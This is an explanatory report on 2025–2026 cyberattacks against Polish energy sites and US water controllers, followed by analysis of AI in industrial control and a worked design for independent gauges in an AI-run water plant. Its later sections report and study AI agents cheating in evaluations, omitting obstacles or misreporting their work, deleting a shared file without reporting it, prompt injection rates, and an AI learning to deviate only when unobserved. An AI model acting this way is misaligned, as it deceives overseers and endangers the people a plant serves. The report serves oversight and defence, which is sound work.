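### Poland in 2025: power without a view

On December 29, 2025, attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million people. They damaged controllers and wiped the computers that ran operator displays at the substations connecting the farms to the grid. Distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely. Security software stopped the malware from erasing data at the heating plant.

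The public accounts describe lost displays, not false ones. The heat stayed on, and the farms kept generating because their local controls didn't need instructions from the grid company. Continuing to run was a good default that day, but it would be a bad one if the grid had too much power and the operator urgently needed the farms to stop.

Investigators blame Russia but disagree about which service was responsible. CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, linked the attackers' infrastructure to a group associated with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The security company ESET attributed the malware, with medium confidence, to Sandworm, the GRU group behind the Ukrainian blackout.

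### False displays and lockouts in the United States

News reports often combine two kinds of attack on American controllers in 2026. The first is the campaign described in advisory AA26-097A, under way since at least March, in which attackers falsify displays and disable alarms. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026), Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos warned that "operators see normal displays" while the process becomes unsafe.

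The advisory gives no example of a gauge or an in-person inspection round exposing a false display. Its main technical check is to compare the running program with a copy known to be good. The FBI and its partners warn that a backup may contain the malicious logic, so restoring it can bring the attack back. They also warn that turning a controller's mode switch to "run" locks in whatever program is loaded, so staff should check the program first.

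The second kind was a wave of attacks on water systems that began in late July. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a joint notice with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reports that intruders changed the network addresses and passwords of two older Rockwell controller models. The utilities knew they could no longer monitor or control the equipment. At least one organization also found altered programs at several sites, so some readings may have been false, but the attacks mainly caused loss of view.

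| Place | What failed | How staff responded |
|---|---|---|
| Braham, Minnesota | Controls for the well and treatment plant | Supplied the town from its water tower while they restarted the plant |
| Plymouth, Minnesota | Controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage lift stations | Disconnected the controllers and ran the sites by hand |
| South St. Paul and Maple Plain, Minnesota | Automated controls or communications | Switched to manual procedures |
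| Clayton County, Georgia | A pump station, at night | Issued a boil-water notice |

An operator in Braham found the pump stopped on a Monday morning, as McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* Workers took manual control and had the water flowing again within a couple of hours. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026), the mayor said that staff isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes. Both accounts could be true if the crew ran the pump by hand first.

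The tower mattered more than the speed of the repair. It usually holds enough drinking water for two days, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, so at an average rate of use, a 90-minute outage would drain about 3% of a full tower. Braham probably built the tower for ordinary reasons, such as steady pressure and fire-fighting, but it also worked as an engineered control. It supplies water by gravity, which an intruder cannot alter through software, and it gave staff hours to find the fault.

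Plymouth's controllers tracked water levels, pressures, pumps and alarms over a cellular network. The city had restored its communications by Tuesday afternoon, and *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports no effect on water levels or quality. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* gives a similar account of South St. Paul and Maple Plain. Officials have said little about which instruments the crews read while they worked by hand, so these cases are better evidence for manual control than for any particular gauge.

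Some utilities did worse, reporting flooding and losses of pressure to the FBI. A loss of pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The severity depended partly on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. But the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI reports in *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* that officials found no evidence of unsafe drinking water.

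The number of victims is uncertain. Minnesota reported more than 30 affected systems, but state officials used "impacted" for any system with confirmed malicious activity, whether or not anyone lost water. Michigan reported nine, all operating "safely," according to Scripps News's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks on its water systems* (2026). *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, summarizes a count of public reports that lists 36 attacks in Minnesota, nine in Michigan and six in Georgia, New Jersey and Alabama together. CISA's figure of more than 100 targeted systems suggests that many victims never made the news.

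### How firmly the evidence points to Iran

The seven US agencies that signed AA26-097A formally assess that a group affiliated with Iran is behind that campaign. There is no such official finding for the July attacks, and the FBI and EPA did not name a culprit in their notice. At the end of July, Minnesota state officials had not established that the same people were behind every incident there.

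At the end of July, US intelligence agencies thought Iran was the likely culprit, and by August 10 they were confident that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps was responsible. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026), they had still not said so publicly because officials disagreed about which part of the Guard Corps did it, and possibly because of some reluctance to contradict President Trump, who had blamed Minnesota's government. The think tank CSIS, in *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, also considers Iran the likely culprit, because the targets and methods fit Iran's earlier attacks. No Iranian group had claimed the attacks by mid-August.

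Iran was therefore probably behind the July intrusions, but the evidence is limited to anonymous officials and a familiar pattern. A utility can decide what to fix without knowing who was responsible, because the intruders mostly targeted controllers that were open to the internet, often with default or weak passwords, and many others could do the same.

### Results, cost and staff

The evidence for CIE consists of worked examples and case studies. There seem to be no published figures for the number of incidents it has prevented, the damage it has avoided or its cost per plant. Culler and colleagues say it lowers the total cost of ownership by preventing expensive outages and retrofits, but they don't give a figure. The utilities in the cases above are not known to have used CIE, though their experience supports some of its elements, namely stored water, local controls and equipment that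 people can work by hand.

Even apparently encouraging comparisons are weak. The Inquirer article notes that Indiana, Maryland and New York require cybersecurity risk assessments for water systems, and that authorities knew of no hacks there in the July campaign. At that point the attacks had reached at least a dozen states. If they had hit 12 of the 50 at random, the chance of missing those three would be:

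(38 ÷ 50) × (37 ÷ 49) × (36 ÷ 48) ≈ 43%

So the laws may have helped, but the result would be unsurprising if they had done nothing. They also require assessments, not physical safeguards.

One objection to CIE is that changing a password or disconnecting a modem would have stopped most of the July attacks, for far less money than new hardware. Gus Serino, a control-system security consultant and former water engineer, said in the Inquirer article that such fixes take little effort or expense and would remove most of the easy targets, though not all the risk. The EPA said in April, in a release republished by DRG News, that improvements are often a matter of procedure rather than expensive upgrades. A utility with an exposed controller and a default password should fix that first. But passwords don't stop an intruder who has stolen them or a contractor who already has access, so physical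 protection is worth paying for where the possible harm is severe.

Small towns have resisted even modest requirements. In 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their reviews of water systems. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, arguing among other things that small towns couldn't afford it. A court halted the change and the EPA withdrew it. The American Water Works Association, which also opposed the rule in court, now wants minimum requirements, along with federal money to help pay for them.

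Staffing is probably a harder problem than the cost of equipment. The United States has more than 150,000 water systems, and many have very few employees. Chris Hughes, whom McLaughlin interviewed, is one of two operators in Cavendish, Vermont. It is hard to imagine the two of them listing every data point in their plant and working through four kinds of manipulation for each. Culler and colleagues estimate that a state agency would need four roles totaling 0.55 to 0.95 of a full-time job, part of it only while the agency is reviewing grants. A state can manage that, but the estimate excludes the work at the utilities.

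One answer is to do the analysis once for many towns. The FBI and EPA notice warns that contractors often give their customers similar setups, so an intruder who has broken into one can use the same method on others. That similarity would also let engineers design one set of safeguards and reuse it.

Another approach is to buy less technology. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had kept remote technology out of his own system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise. The utilities director in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, has refused for years to connect the city's waterworks to the outside world, and it was largely unaffected by the July attacks. Remote monitoring saves labor, so a town that gives it up has to send people to check the equipment more often.

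Manual operation needs people too. If one crew in Plymouth had to visit all 16 affected sites, at 20 minutes each including the drive, one round would take more than five hours. If a sewage lift station overflows after two hours without its pump, one crew would be too slow, but four could finish a round in 80 minutes. A plant that has cut staff because of automation may not have four crews, and its remaining staff may never have run it by hand.

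The usual response is to practice manual operation. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to stay able to operate manually and to test their backup arrangements routinely. Culler and colleagues suggest writing the requirement into grants. In their example, a microgrid must power a hospital for seven days even without automation, and the applicant has to explain how staff would run it. Practice takes working hours, and an inexperienced operator can make a mistake on a live plant. It's still better to discover gaps in the staff's knowledge during practice than during an emergency.

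A drill can also reveal that the manual controls depend on the PLC. Many pumps have a switch marked "hand," "off" and "auto." If the "hand" position is wired directly to the motor's contactor, the pump will start without the PLC, but if the switch is only an input to the PLC, it is useless when an intruder has locked everyone out. A pump running in "hand" may also bypass the automatic level control that normally stops it, so the tower can overflow unless someone watches a level gauge that still works.

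## AI in industrial control and the reliability of its reports

A plant with too few people to visit its pumps has obvious uses for software that watches the equipment, adjusts it and writes up what happened. Companies use or sell AI for five kinds of work in industrial plants, and a false output does different harm in each:

| Use | What the AI does | What a false output can do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Sets valves, fans or setpoints itself | Change the process immediately |
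| Advice to operators | Suggests settings that a person accepts or rejects | Persuade someone to make a harmful change |
| Alarm summaries | Groups and ranks alarms | Bury the one that matters |
| Maintenance planning | Predicts failures and schedules work | Leave a faulty instrument in service |
| Report writing | Turns logs and notes into shift reports | Give the next shift a false history |

AI that controls a plant directly usually relies on models trained on the plant's own sensor data, while AI that writes reports relies on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies places predictive models at the levels with sensors, controllers, SCADA and historians, and language models mostly on the business network, where they sometimes work on data exported from the plant. But the boundary is shifting. Some PLCs now run small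 trained models, and some vendors build AI into devices that may need an internet connection to work.

### Direct control in data centers and chemical plants

The best-known case is the cooling of Google's data centers. In 2016 the company's AI laboratory, DeepMind, reported that software recommending settings to operators had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so by 2018 Google was letting the software adjust the cooling itself. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of possible changes and chose the combination that used the least energy within set safety limits. The savings averaged about 30%. A later trial on the cooling systems of two other facilities saved about 9% and 13%.

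Google kept several safeguards. The local control system checked every instruction against its own limits, and operators could return to ordinary automation at any time. These checks stop plainly dangerous commands, but if the AI and the local controller rely on the same temperature sensor, a wrong reading can make a dangerous command look safe, and the checks will not stop it.

In early 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a machine-learning controller run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. It operated distillation column valves that staff had adjusted by hand. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller permanently in 2023 after about a year of trials and reported using 40% less steam than under manual control. In 2025 Yokogawa announced a larger installation at a Saudi Aramco gas plant.

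Grid control rooms have been more cautious. In 2025 the organization that runs most of California's grid announced a pilot in which a language model reads reports of power-plant and line outages, which engineers otherwise search by hand. People still decide how to respond, but an omission from a summary could affect their decisions.

The companies involved supplied all of these figures. The results are good evidence that learned controllers can run real equipment for long periods, but they measure energy and steam, and provide little evidence of how the software behaves when a sensor reading is false.

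### What the joint guidance asks for

The guidance is voluntary. It lists ten risks, and three of them bear directly on whether staff can tell that an AI is wrong.

Drift means that a model becomes less accurate as the plant changes. If a model learned the normal behavior of a water pipe with one pump and the plant installs a bigger one, its predictions may be wrong from then on, even if every instrument works correctly. Such errors are hard to trace because a learned model has no equivalent of the line of PLC code that an engineer can find when a pump stops at 9 bar. The agencies recommend tools that explain a model's decisions, but acknowledge that these may not be adequate for OT. Operators who rely on AI can also miss problems that it misses, and may lose the skill to run the plant without it.

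The agencies also want operators to compare an AI's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks 500 pumps once a day and wrongly reports a fault in 1% of the checks, and one pump a week is failing. The model makes 3,500 checks a week and produces about 35 false warnings for each real one. Describing the model as "99% accurate" would not show this ratio.

The guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can fabricate plausible data. It also advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. This advice is hard to apply to a cooling system that makes 288 decisions a day, because a person can realistically supervise and override the software but not approve each one.

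In Section 4.1 of the guidance, on oversight, the agencies advise plants to list every AI component and everything that relies on one, log the inputs and outputs, and set thresholds for safe behavior. The log should identify the AI separately from people and other machines so that investigators can tell which of them took each action. Where AI updates control logic, the agencies suggest having a person step in when triggered by a safety threshold, a change of state or the output of an "alternative sensor." They also prefer designs that push data out of the plant network without giving the AI a lasting way back in, which prevents a false AI report from directly moving a valve, though it can still mislead a person.

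Section 4.2 recommends failsafe mechanisms so that an AI can fail without disrupting critical operations. Staff need to know how to bypass or replace it, and the plant's safety procedures and incident plans should cover its failures. Elsewhere, the guidance recommends that every process using AI be able to return to traditional automation or manual control. In a press release, NSA (2025) summarized the advice as adopting AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

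The guidance comes close to asking for independent measurement but does not do so. Besides the alternative sensors in section 4.1, it suggests training staff to check AI output against human senses, vibration or temperature sensors, and voltage readings. A technician with a voltmeter may well be an out-of-band check. But the agencies never say that the alternative sensor must be beyond the AI's reach, and a vibration sensor that reports through the same SCADA server would satisfy the wording. Their worked example of a maintenance system ideally puts the tools for monitoring the AI on the existing operator displays. This is convenient for operators, but anyone who controls those displays could falsify the plant's readings and the checks on the AI together.

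### Honest errors

Suppose an AI's shift report gives the pressure in the pump room as a normal 5 bar when it is really 8. Staff could not tell from that sentence whether the AI made a mistake, someone tampered with it or its data, or it failed to get a reading and reported the check as done.

An AI can make some honest errors because its input is wrong. When the span has been rewritten, for example, all the plant's records indicate 5 bar, so an AI that summarizes them accurately will produce a false report. A better model would make the same error unless it also had the raw signal or some other measurement to compare with the records.

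Other errors come from the AI itself. Google's July 2026 model for controlling robots, for example, watches video to judge how far a job has progressed. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it sorted video frames into five stages of completion with 57.4% accuracy, better than the other models they compared. It found the moment when a particular event happened with 91.3% accuracy. Many of the wrong stages may have been off by only one, and the examples are jobs like tightening a light bulb. Still, a plant would take a considerable risk by relying on such a model to confirm that a valve was fully closed.

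### Attacks through the AI or its data

If an AI has permission to change setpoints, an intruder who takes it over can change them too. An intruder can also influence the AI without breaking into it, by altering the data it learns from, as the malicious plants did to the shared attack detector in the simulation described earlier. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model treats text it was only supposed to read as an instruction. An AI that writes shift reports may read work orders, emails and suppliers' documents, some of them written by outsiders.

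The security company Gray Swan tests models for this weakness. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a 94.3% success rate over 15 attempts against one Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This is probably the chance that at least one of the 15 attempts works. If the attempts were independent, each would need only about a 17% chance of success. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant. These tests covered general-purpose models, and a plant can lower the odds by restricting what its AI can read and change. It can't easily restrict everything, because an assistant needs to read work orders to be useful for planning maintenance.

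### Misreporting by the AI itself

An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, can also omit or misstate parts of its own work without any outside interference. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

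The omission matters more in a plant than it might in an office. If a gauge is behind a locked door, "round completed, no abnormal readings" can be true of the gauges that someone read and still leave a failing pipe unnoticed.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, more broadly measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal, each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of every variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

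| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences are reliable enough to influence a purchase. The joint guidance encourages operators to ask whether a vendor's AI can run on site without a constant connection. A model with downloadable weights is the obvious way to do that, but the four in this test cheated far more than the best closed models.

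An agent can take a forbidden shortcut and describe it accurately, so a cheating rate doesn't measure how often reports are false. In one of the test runs, though, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report. An agent in a plant might do something comparable by widening the alarm limits when asked to reduce the number of active alarms.

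Asking the AI what it did is a poor check. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined models that had to find a hidden string by hacking into a simulated system within set rules. A second AI reviewed each run for violations and may have missed some. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, the highest rate of the five models. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, at 7.8%. When the researchers asked about the attempts afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge them and described them as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

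AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive, and some models seem to have misunderstood the rules. An AI's intent makes little difference to an operator who needs the true pressure, but the pattern of its errors matters. A model that misreads blurred photographs will be wrong more or less at random, while an agent that hides obstacles will be wrong mainly when something has gone badly. A second copy of that agent's model may leave out the same information.

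These tests involved coding, office work and hacking exercises rather than industrial plants, and some gave the agent tempting shortcuts that a well-designed plant would remove. They also provide no direct evidence about learned controllers like those for data-center cooling, which don't write accounts of their work. The tests do show that language-model agents sometimes misreport what they have done, at rates that vary enormously between models, and nobody should assume the rate falls to zero for shift reports.

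### When AI reads the gauge

A dial gauge is a good check on a plant's computers because a person reads it directly, but robots are starting to take over that job. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot walks through industrial sites and photographs thermometers, pressure gauges and sight glasses. Moore (2026) notes that such robots were doing these inspections before the latest AI models arrived.

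Those models have made reading the photographs much more accurate. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, report Google's own test of instrument reading from April:

| Model | Correct readings |
|---|---|
| New model (1.6), able to zoom in and run code | 93% |
| New model without these tools | 86% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, for comparison | 67% |
| Previous version (1.5) | 23% |

In the first row, the model zooms in on the needle, marks points on the scale and runs a short program to calculate the proportions. The July successor also reads digital displays, rulers and liquid thermometers, and Hansen and Xu tested it on ten types of instrument. The April announcement doesn't state how close a reading had to be to count as correct, so the 93% figure is hard to interpret. An error of one small division is harmless on most gauges, but confusing bar with psi is not.

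Robots can check gauges more often than people can. The chance that a check falls during a 15-minute deviation is 12.5% with checks every two hours and 50% with checks every half hour. A robot that checks every half hour and reads the gauge correctly 93% of the time would catch about 46% of such deviations. But on a route with 40 gauges, it would also get about 134 of its 1,920 daily readings wrong. Some of these errors would be too small to matter, and a second photograph would correct others, unless glare or dirty glass spoils both photographs.

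The more serious problem is that the reading now depends on a camera, a robot, a network and a model. If the suspected party can alter any of these, the log can show 5 bar while the needle correctly shows 8. If the AI that controls the pump also reads the dial, the plant has lost the separate reader that made the gauge useful. The same may be true if the controller and the dial reader are different products that use the same underlying model. Even without tampering, an AI that receives the control room's figure along with the photograph may shift its reading towards that figure, as a person who expects 5 bar does.

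AI can affect a gauge's reliability without being connected to it. Suppose a maintenance model rates a gauge as reliable and extends the interval between its proof tests from one year to three. If the gauge develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, the chance that it is faulty when someone needs it rises from about 1% to 3%. If the gauge is less reliable than the model predicts, the chance is higher, and less frequent testing delays the discovery of the error. An AI that writes calibration instructions can do more damage. At Texas City, the level transmitter's data sheet described a liquid that the tower no longer held. If an AI had copied the sheet's figures into a work order, even a careful technician following it would have calibrated the transmitter for the wrong liquid.

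Even when a person reads the gauge, an AI may be the only reader of that person's notes. An inspector might write, "Pump room gauge 8, control room says 5. Told the shift lead. Couldn't get to the upper gauge, ladder missing." A summary for the plant manager might become "Round completed, minor gauge discrepancy reported." Every word is defensible, but the summary omits the 3 bar difference and the unread gauge, and the manager has no reason to ask for the original page.

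## Independent measurement for a plant run by AI

A manager who reads only an AI's summary can't tell what it left out, but can still send someone to the pump room to look at the gauge. The case for keeping that option in a plant run by AI rests on four premises:

1. The AI can influence both the process and the account of it that people receive.
2. Some of the harms it could cause show up in physical quantities.
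3. People can measure those quantities by a path that the AI can't alter.
4. Someone will read the result and act on it in time.

If all four conditions hold, the AI can't make a dangerous state look safe, at least for the quantities that people measure this way. This is a much weaker claim than that the AI is safe. It holds regardless of why the AI's account is wrong, because an honest mistake, an intruder's tampering and an agent's failure to mention a problem would all show up as a mismatch with the gauge.

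### Testing the premises

How much an AI can influence depends on its permissions. An AI that only writes shift reports can't open a valve, though it may persuade someone else to. If it only adjusts pumps, it doesn't write the reports, but it may change the values they rely on if it can write to the controller. A plant could keep one AI from influencing both the equipment and the reports by giving control and reporting to separate systems that share no access or data. That would be worth doing, but a small utility will probably buy one product that does both.

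Burst pipes, empty tanks and badly disinfected water all show up in physical quantities, so the second premise holds as long as it claims only that some harms do. The hard part is choosing which quantities to measure.

People who want measurements the AI can't alter have to check each instrument separately. Even a handheld chlorine tester may not be independent of the AI. EPA's *Drinking Water Instrumentation Data Integrity Checklists* (2022) recommend keeping such a tester's firmware up to date and switching off its Bluetooth adapter between uses, partly to avoid unintended communication. If the AI manages the plant's software updates, it could alter the tester through its firmware. Test strips have no firmware, and US rules let states approve one type for measuring free chlorine.

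The fourth premise is the weakest, as the accidents at Texas City and Buncefield showed. Having an AI run the plant may weaken it further, because staff who rarely run the plant themselves are less likely to recognize an odd reading. CISA and its partner agencies also warn that when an AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

### Current practice and its extension

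Water utilities already do much of what the argument calls for, but to catch faulty instruments and outside intruders:

| Current practice or advice | Extension to a plant run by AI |
|---|---|
| Utilities check online chlorine analyzers against hand-tested samples | Staff also compare the hand test with what the AI reports, and the AI doesn't see the result first |
| EPA suggests checking that the analyzer's own display matches SCADA | Staff do this at times the AI can't predict |
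| A hardwired thermostat backs up a battery's digital temperature limit, in the worked example by Lampe and colleagues | The backup guards against the plant's own AI as well as intruders |
| CISA and its partners suggest alternative sensors for checking AI output | The alternative sensor must be out of the AI's reach |

The left-hand column is well supported. For example, EPA's *Method 334.0* lets a utility use any type of online chlorine analyzer for compliance if it pairs the analyzer with an approved hand-sampling method. The right-hand column is an extrapolation, and no utility seems to have tested the whole arrangement as a check on AI.

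### A town water plant

This example uses an imaginary town of 6,000 people that takes its water from a mountain lake. The plant adds chlorine but doesn't filter the water, which US rules permit unless the state decides filtration is necessary. The treated water collects in a tank with a cross-section of 100 square meters and a normal depth of 4 meters, so the tank normally holds 400 cubic meters. Pumps send the water to the town through a pipe that normally runs at 5 bar. The town uses 100 cubic meters an hour on average and 150 at peak times. An AI sets the pumps and the chlorine dose and writes the daily report. These figures are assumptions, but the chlorine limits below are real.

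**Too little chlorine.** Some chlorine, called the residual, has to remain in the water after treatment. Under *Disinfection*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), the residual in water entering the town's pipes can't be below 0.2 milligrams per liter (mg/L) for more than four hours. Four hours is a reasonable time to harm for the design, although nobody necessarily falls ill by then.

If the AI stops the chlorine feeder, the tank delays the effect. Suppose the residual starts at 1.0 mg/L, the tank mixes completely, and as much water flows in as out:

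residual after t hours = 1.0 × e^(−t × flow ÷ volume)

At average flow, the residual reaches 0.2 mg/L after 6.4 hours, and at peak flow after 4.3 hours. But if the water moves through the tank without mixing, the residual stays at 1.0 mg/L for four hours (2.7 hours at peak flow) and then suddenly drops to zero. The plant has to allow for this drop, so if staff need an hour to restore the chlorine, they would have to take a sample every three hours, day and night.

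A small plant can't staff that, so a second analyzer does the continuous reading. It has its own sample tap, display and power supply, and no data connection. The purchase order should follow the advice of Lampe and colleagues to list every part that could join a network, even if the manufacturer has disabled it. According to EPA's checklists, one common type of analyzer leaves the factory with 4 mA standing for zero and 20 mA for 5 mg/L. A relay that should act at 0.5 mg/L therefore has to trip at:

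4 mA + 16 mA × (0.5 ÷ 5) = 5.6 mA

A broken wire also trips the relay. When it trips, the relay sounds an alarm on the operator's phone through a separate dialer and starts a backup feeder at the tank outlet, at a rate someone has set by hand. The federal rule lets unfiltered plants choose between backup equipment that starts automatically and a device that stops delivery when the residual is below 0.2 mg/L. A plant can't use the shut-off if the state decides it would interfere with fire protection or cause an unreasonable health risk. Chlorine added at the outlet has little time to work, so the operator may still have to issue a boil-water notice.

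**Too much chlorine.** One of the state rules compiled by Pennsylvania DEP, that state's environmental agency, sets a maximum of 4.0 mg/L. Oregon Health Authority's *Disinfectant Residual Monitoring* warns that water well above the maximum level could irritate the eyes and nose and cause stomach discomfort and anemia. The best protection is a feeder that is too small to overdose the water. One mg/L is one gram per cubic meter, so:

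dose in mg/L = feed rate in grams per hour ÷ flow in cubic meters per hour

A feeder that can't deliver more than 300 grams an hour gives at most 2 mg/L when 150 cubic meters of water an hour flow into the tank. But if the AI slows the supply pump to 50 cubic meters an hour, the same feeder can give 6 mg/L. So the plant also needs a flow switch that cuts power to the feeder when the flow drops below 80 cubic meters an hour, which keeps the dose at or below 3.75 mg/L.

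**Tank level.** If the supply pump stops at peak demand, the level falls by 1.5 meters an hour. After two hours it is down to 1 meter, where the outlet pumps start to draw in air. A float switch at 2.5 meters gives the operator an hour's warning. This switch only sounds an alarm, because no automatic response is clearly safe. Restarting the supply pump could send contaminated water into the tank, since someone may have stopped it because the lake was contaminated. Stopping the outlet pumps would cut off the town. A second float switch stops the outlet pumps at 1 meter, because running dry would wreck them. If the tank overfills, an overflow pipe carries away the excess.

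**Outlet pressure** can become dangerous within minutes, too quickly for people on rounds to catch, so the plant relies on the 9 bar switch and 10 bar relief valve from the earlier pipe example. The dial gauge is for catching slower problems, such as pressure that stays at 8 bar for weeks.

| | Chlorine residual | Tank level | Outlet pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent instrument | Second analyzer, plus a hand test | Float gauge on the side of the tank | 0–16 bar dial gauge with a maximum needle |
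| Who calibrates it | Outside technician, with a standard solution | Operator, with a tape measure | Outside technician, with a reference gauge |
| Who reads it | Operator on rounds | Operator on rounds | Operator on rounds |
| Time to harm | 4 hours below 0.2 mg/L | 2 hours at peak demand | Minutes |
| Reading interval without hardwired devices | 3 hours | 1 hour | Too short for people |
| Hardwired limit | Backup feeder starts at 0.5 mg/L; main feeder can't exceed 3.75 mg/L | Alarm at 2.5 m; outlet pumps stop at 1 m | Pumps stop at 9 bar; relief valve opens at 10 bar |
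| Largest acceptable difference from the AI's figure | 0.15 mg/L | 10 cm | 0.5 bar |

The intervals allow one hour for the response. With the hardwired devices in place, the operator can make two rounds a day to catch slow deviations and check that the instruments still work. The switches and alarms handle fast deviations.

### When the readings disagree

EPA's checklists call for a weekly comparison of the online chlorine analyzer with a hand-tested sample. The two readings should agree within 0.10 mg/L or 15%, whichever is larger, so the acceptable difference for a residual of 1.0 mg/L is 0.15 mg/L. The federal rule in eCFR's *Analytical and monitoring requirements* requires calibration against a hand sample slightly more often, at least every five days, unless the state has approved another procedure.

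Most disagreements between the independent measurements and the digital readouts will have ordinary causes, such as old reagent. Two rounds a day with three comparisons each make 2,190 comparisons a year. If 1% of them fail for such reasons, the operator will have about 22 false alarms a year. An operator who shut down the AI every time would soon stop making the comparisons, so the first response should be to repeat the measurement with a fresh sample or a second gauge.

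If the difference remains, the operator takes control of the equipment from the AI and runs it by hand or at fixed settings. Until someone finds the cause, the operator acts on whichever reading would be more dangerous if true. The operator on duty must be able to take over without asking anyone, and especially without first asking the AI to explain, because a tired operator can easily accept a fluent explanation from the system under suspicion.

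The AI should also not receive the independent readings until it has filed its own. Otherwise it could adjust its report to match them, even if no one intended it to. Recording the independent readings in a paper log is an inexpensive way to keep them from the AI until then.

### Why reading times should be unpredictable

If people read a gauge at intervals of T, they catch a deviation of length d with probability d ÷ T, but only if its timing is unrelated to theirs. An AI that runs the plant probably knows the shift schedule and may have written it. If training or software updates favor settings that lead to fewer complaints, the AI could learn to run the pumps hard only when nobody is checking, without planning to deceive anyone.

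If an operator always makes rounds at 9 a.m. and 2 p.m., a two-hour deviation between them could go undetected indefinitely. Random timing makes a recurring deviation much easier to catch. Suppose the operator divides an eight-hour shift into two halves and makes one round at a random moment in each. A two-hour deviation that falls within one half then has a 2 ÷ 4, or 50%, chance of coinciding with a round. If it happens every working day, the chance that it goes undetected for a week of five shifts is about 3%.

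The operator can pick the times by rolling dice at the start of the shift. The plant's scheduling software shouldn't choose them, and people who try to pick random times in their heads tend to fall into habits. Under federal rules, small utilities that take hand samples instead of monitoring continuously can't take all of a day's samples at the same time. This is a weak precedent because it spreads the samples out without making them unpredictable.

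Random timing makes the gaps between rounds uneven. A round early in one half and another late in the next can be almost eight hours apart, so anything that has to be caught within a fixed time still needs a hardwired alarm.

If every round falls in the day shift, the AI runs unobserved for the other 16 hours. One surprise visit a week, at a random time on a random night, has a 12.5% chance of coinciding with a two-hour deviation that occurs every night. At that rate, it would take 12 weeks to have an 80% chance of catching the deviation. A chart recorder on the independent analyzer would show it the next morning, so the visits would mainly serve to check the recorder.

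The AI may also learn from a gate badge or a camera that the operator is coming. This matters more for quantities that can change quickly. With ten minutes' warning, an AI could bring the pressure from 8 bar back to 5. It couldn't do much about a tank that was 2 meters too low, because an extra 100 cubic meters an hour raises the level by only 17 cm in ten minutes. Chlorine in a well-mixed tank changes just as slowly. An operator can still find evidence of a wrong level or chlorine concentration hours later, but fast-changing quantities such as pressure need a gauge with a maximum needle or a recorder.

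### Staff time and cost

There seem to be no published costs for an arrangement like this. Water Online (2026), in an article that promotes online sensors, lists the expenses of hand sampling as labor, fuel, driving and laboratory work, but gives no amounts. The staff time follows from the schedule, if we assume how long each task takes:

| Task | Assumed time | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds a day | 20 minutes each | 243 |
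| One surprise night visit a week | 90 minutes with driving | 78 |
| Testing switches and alarms every three months | Half a day for two people | 32 |
| Total | | 353 |

That is about a sixth of a full-time job. At an assumed $50 an hour, including benefits, the work costs roughly $18,000 a year, or $3 per resident. Without the hardwired devices, sampling every three hours would require someone at the plant around the clock. That would take 8,760 hours a year, more than four full-time jobs, and cost about $73 per resident.

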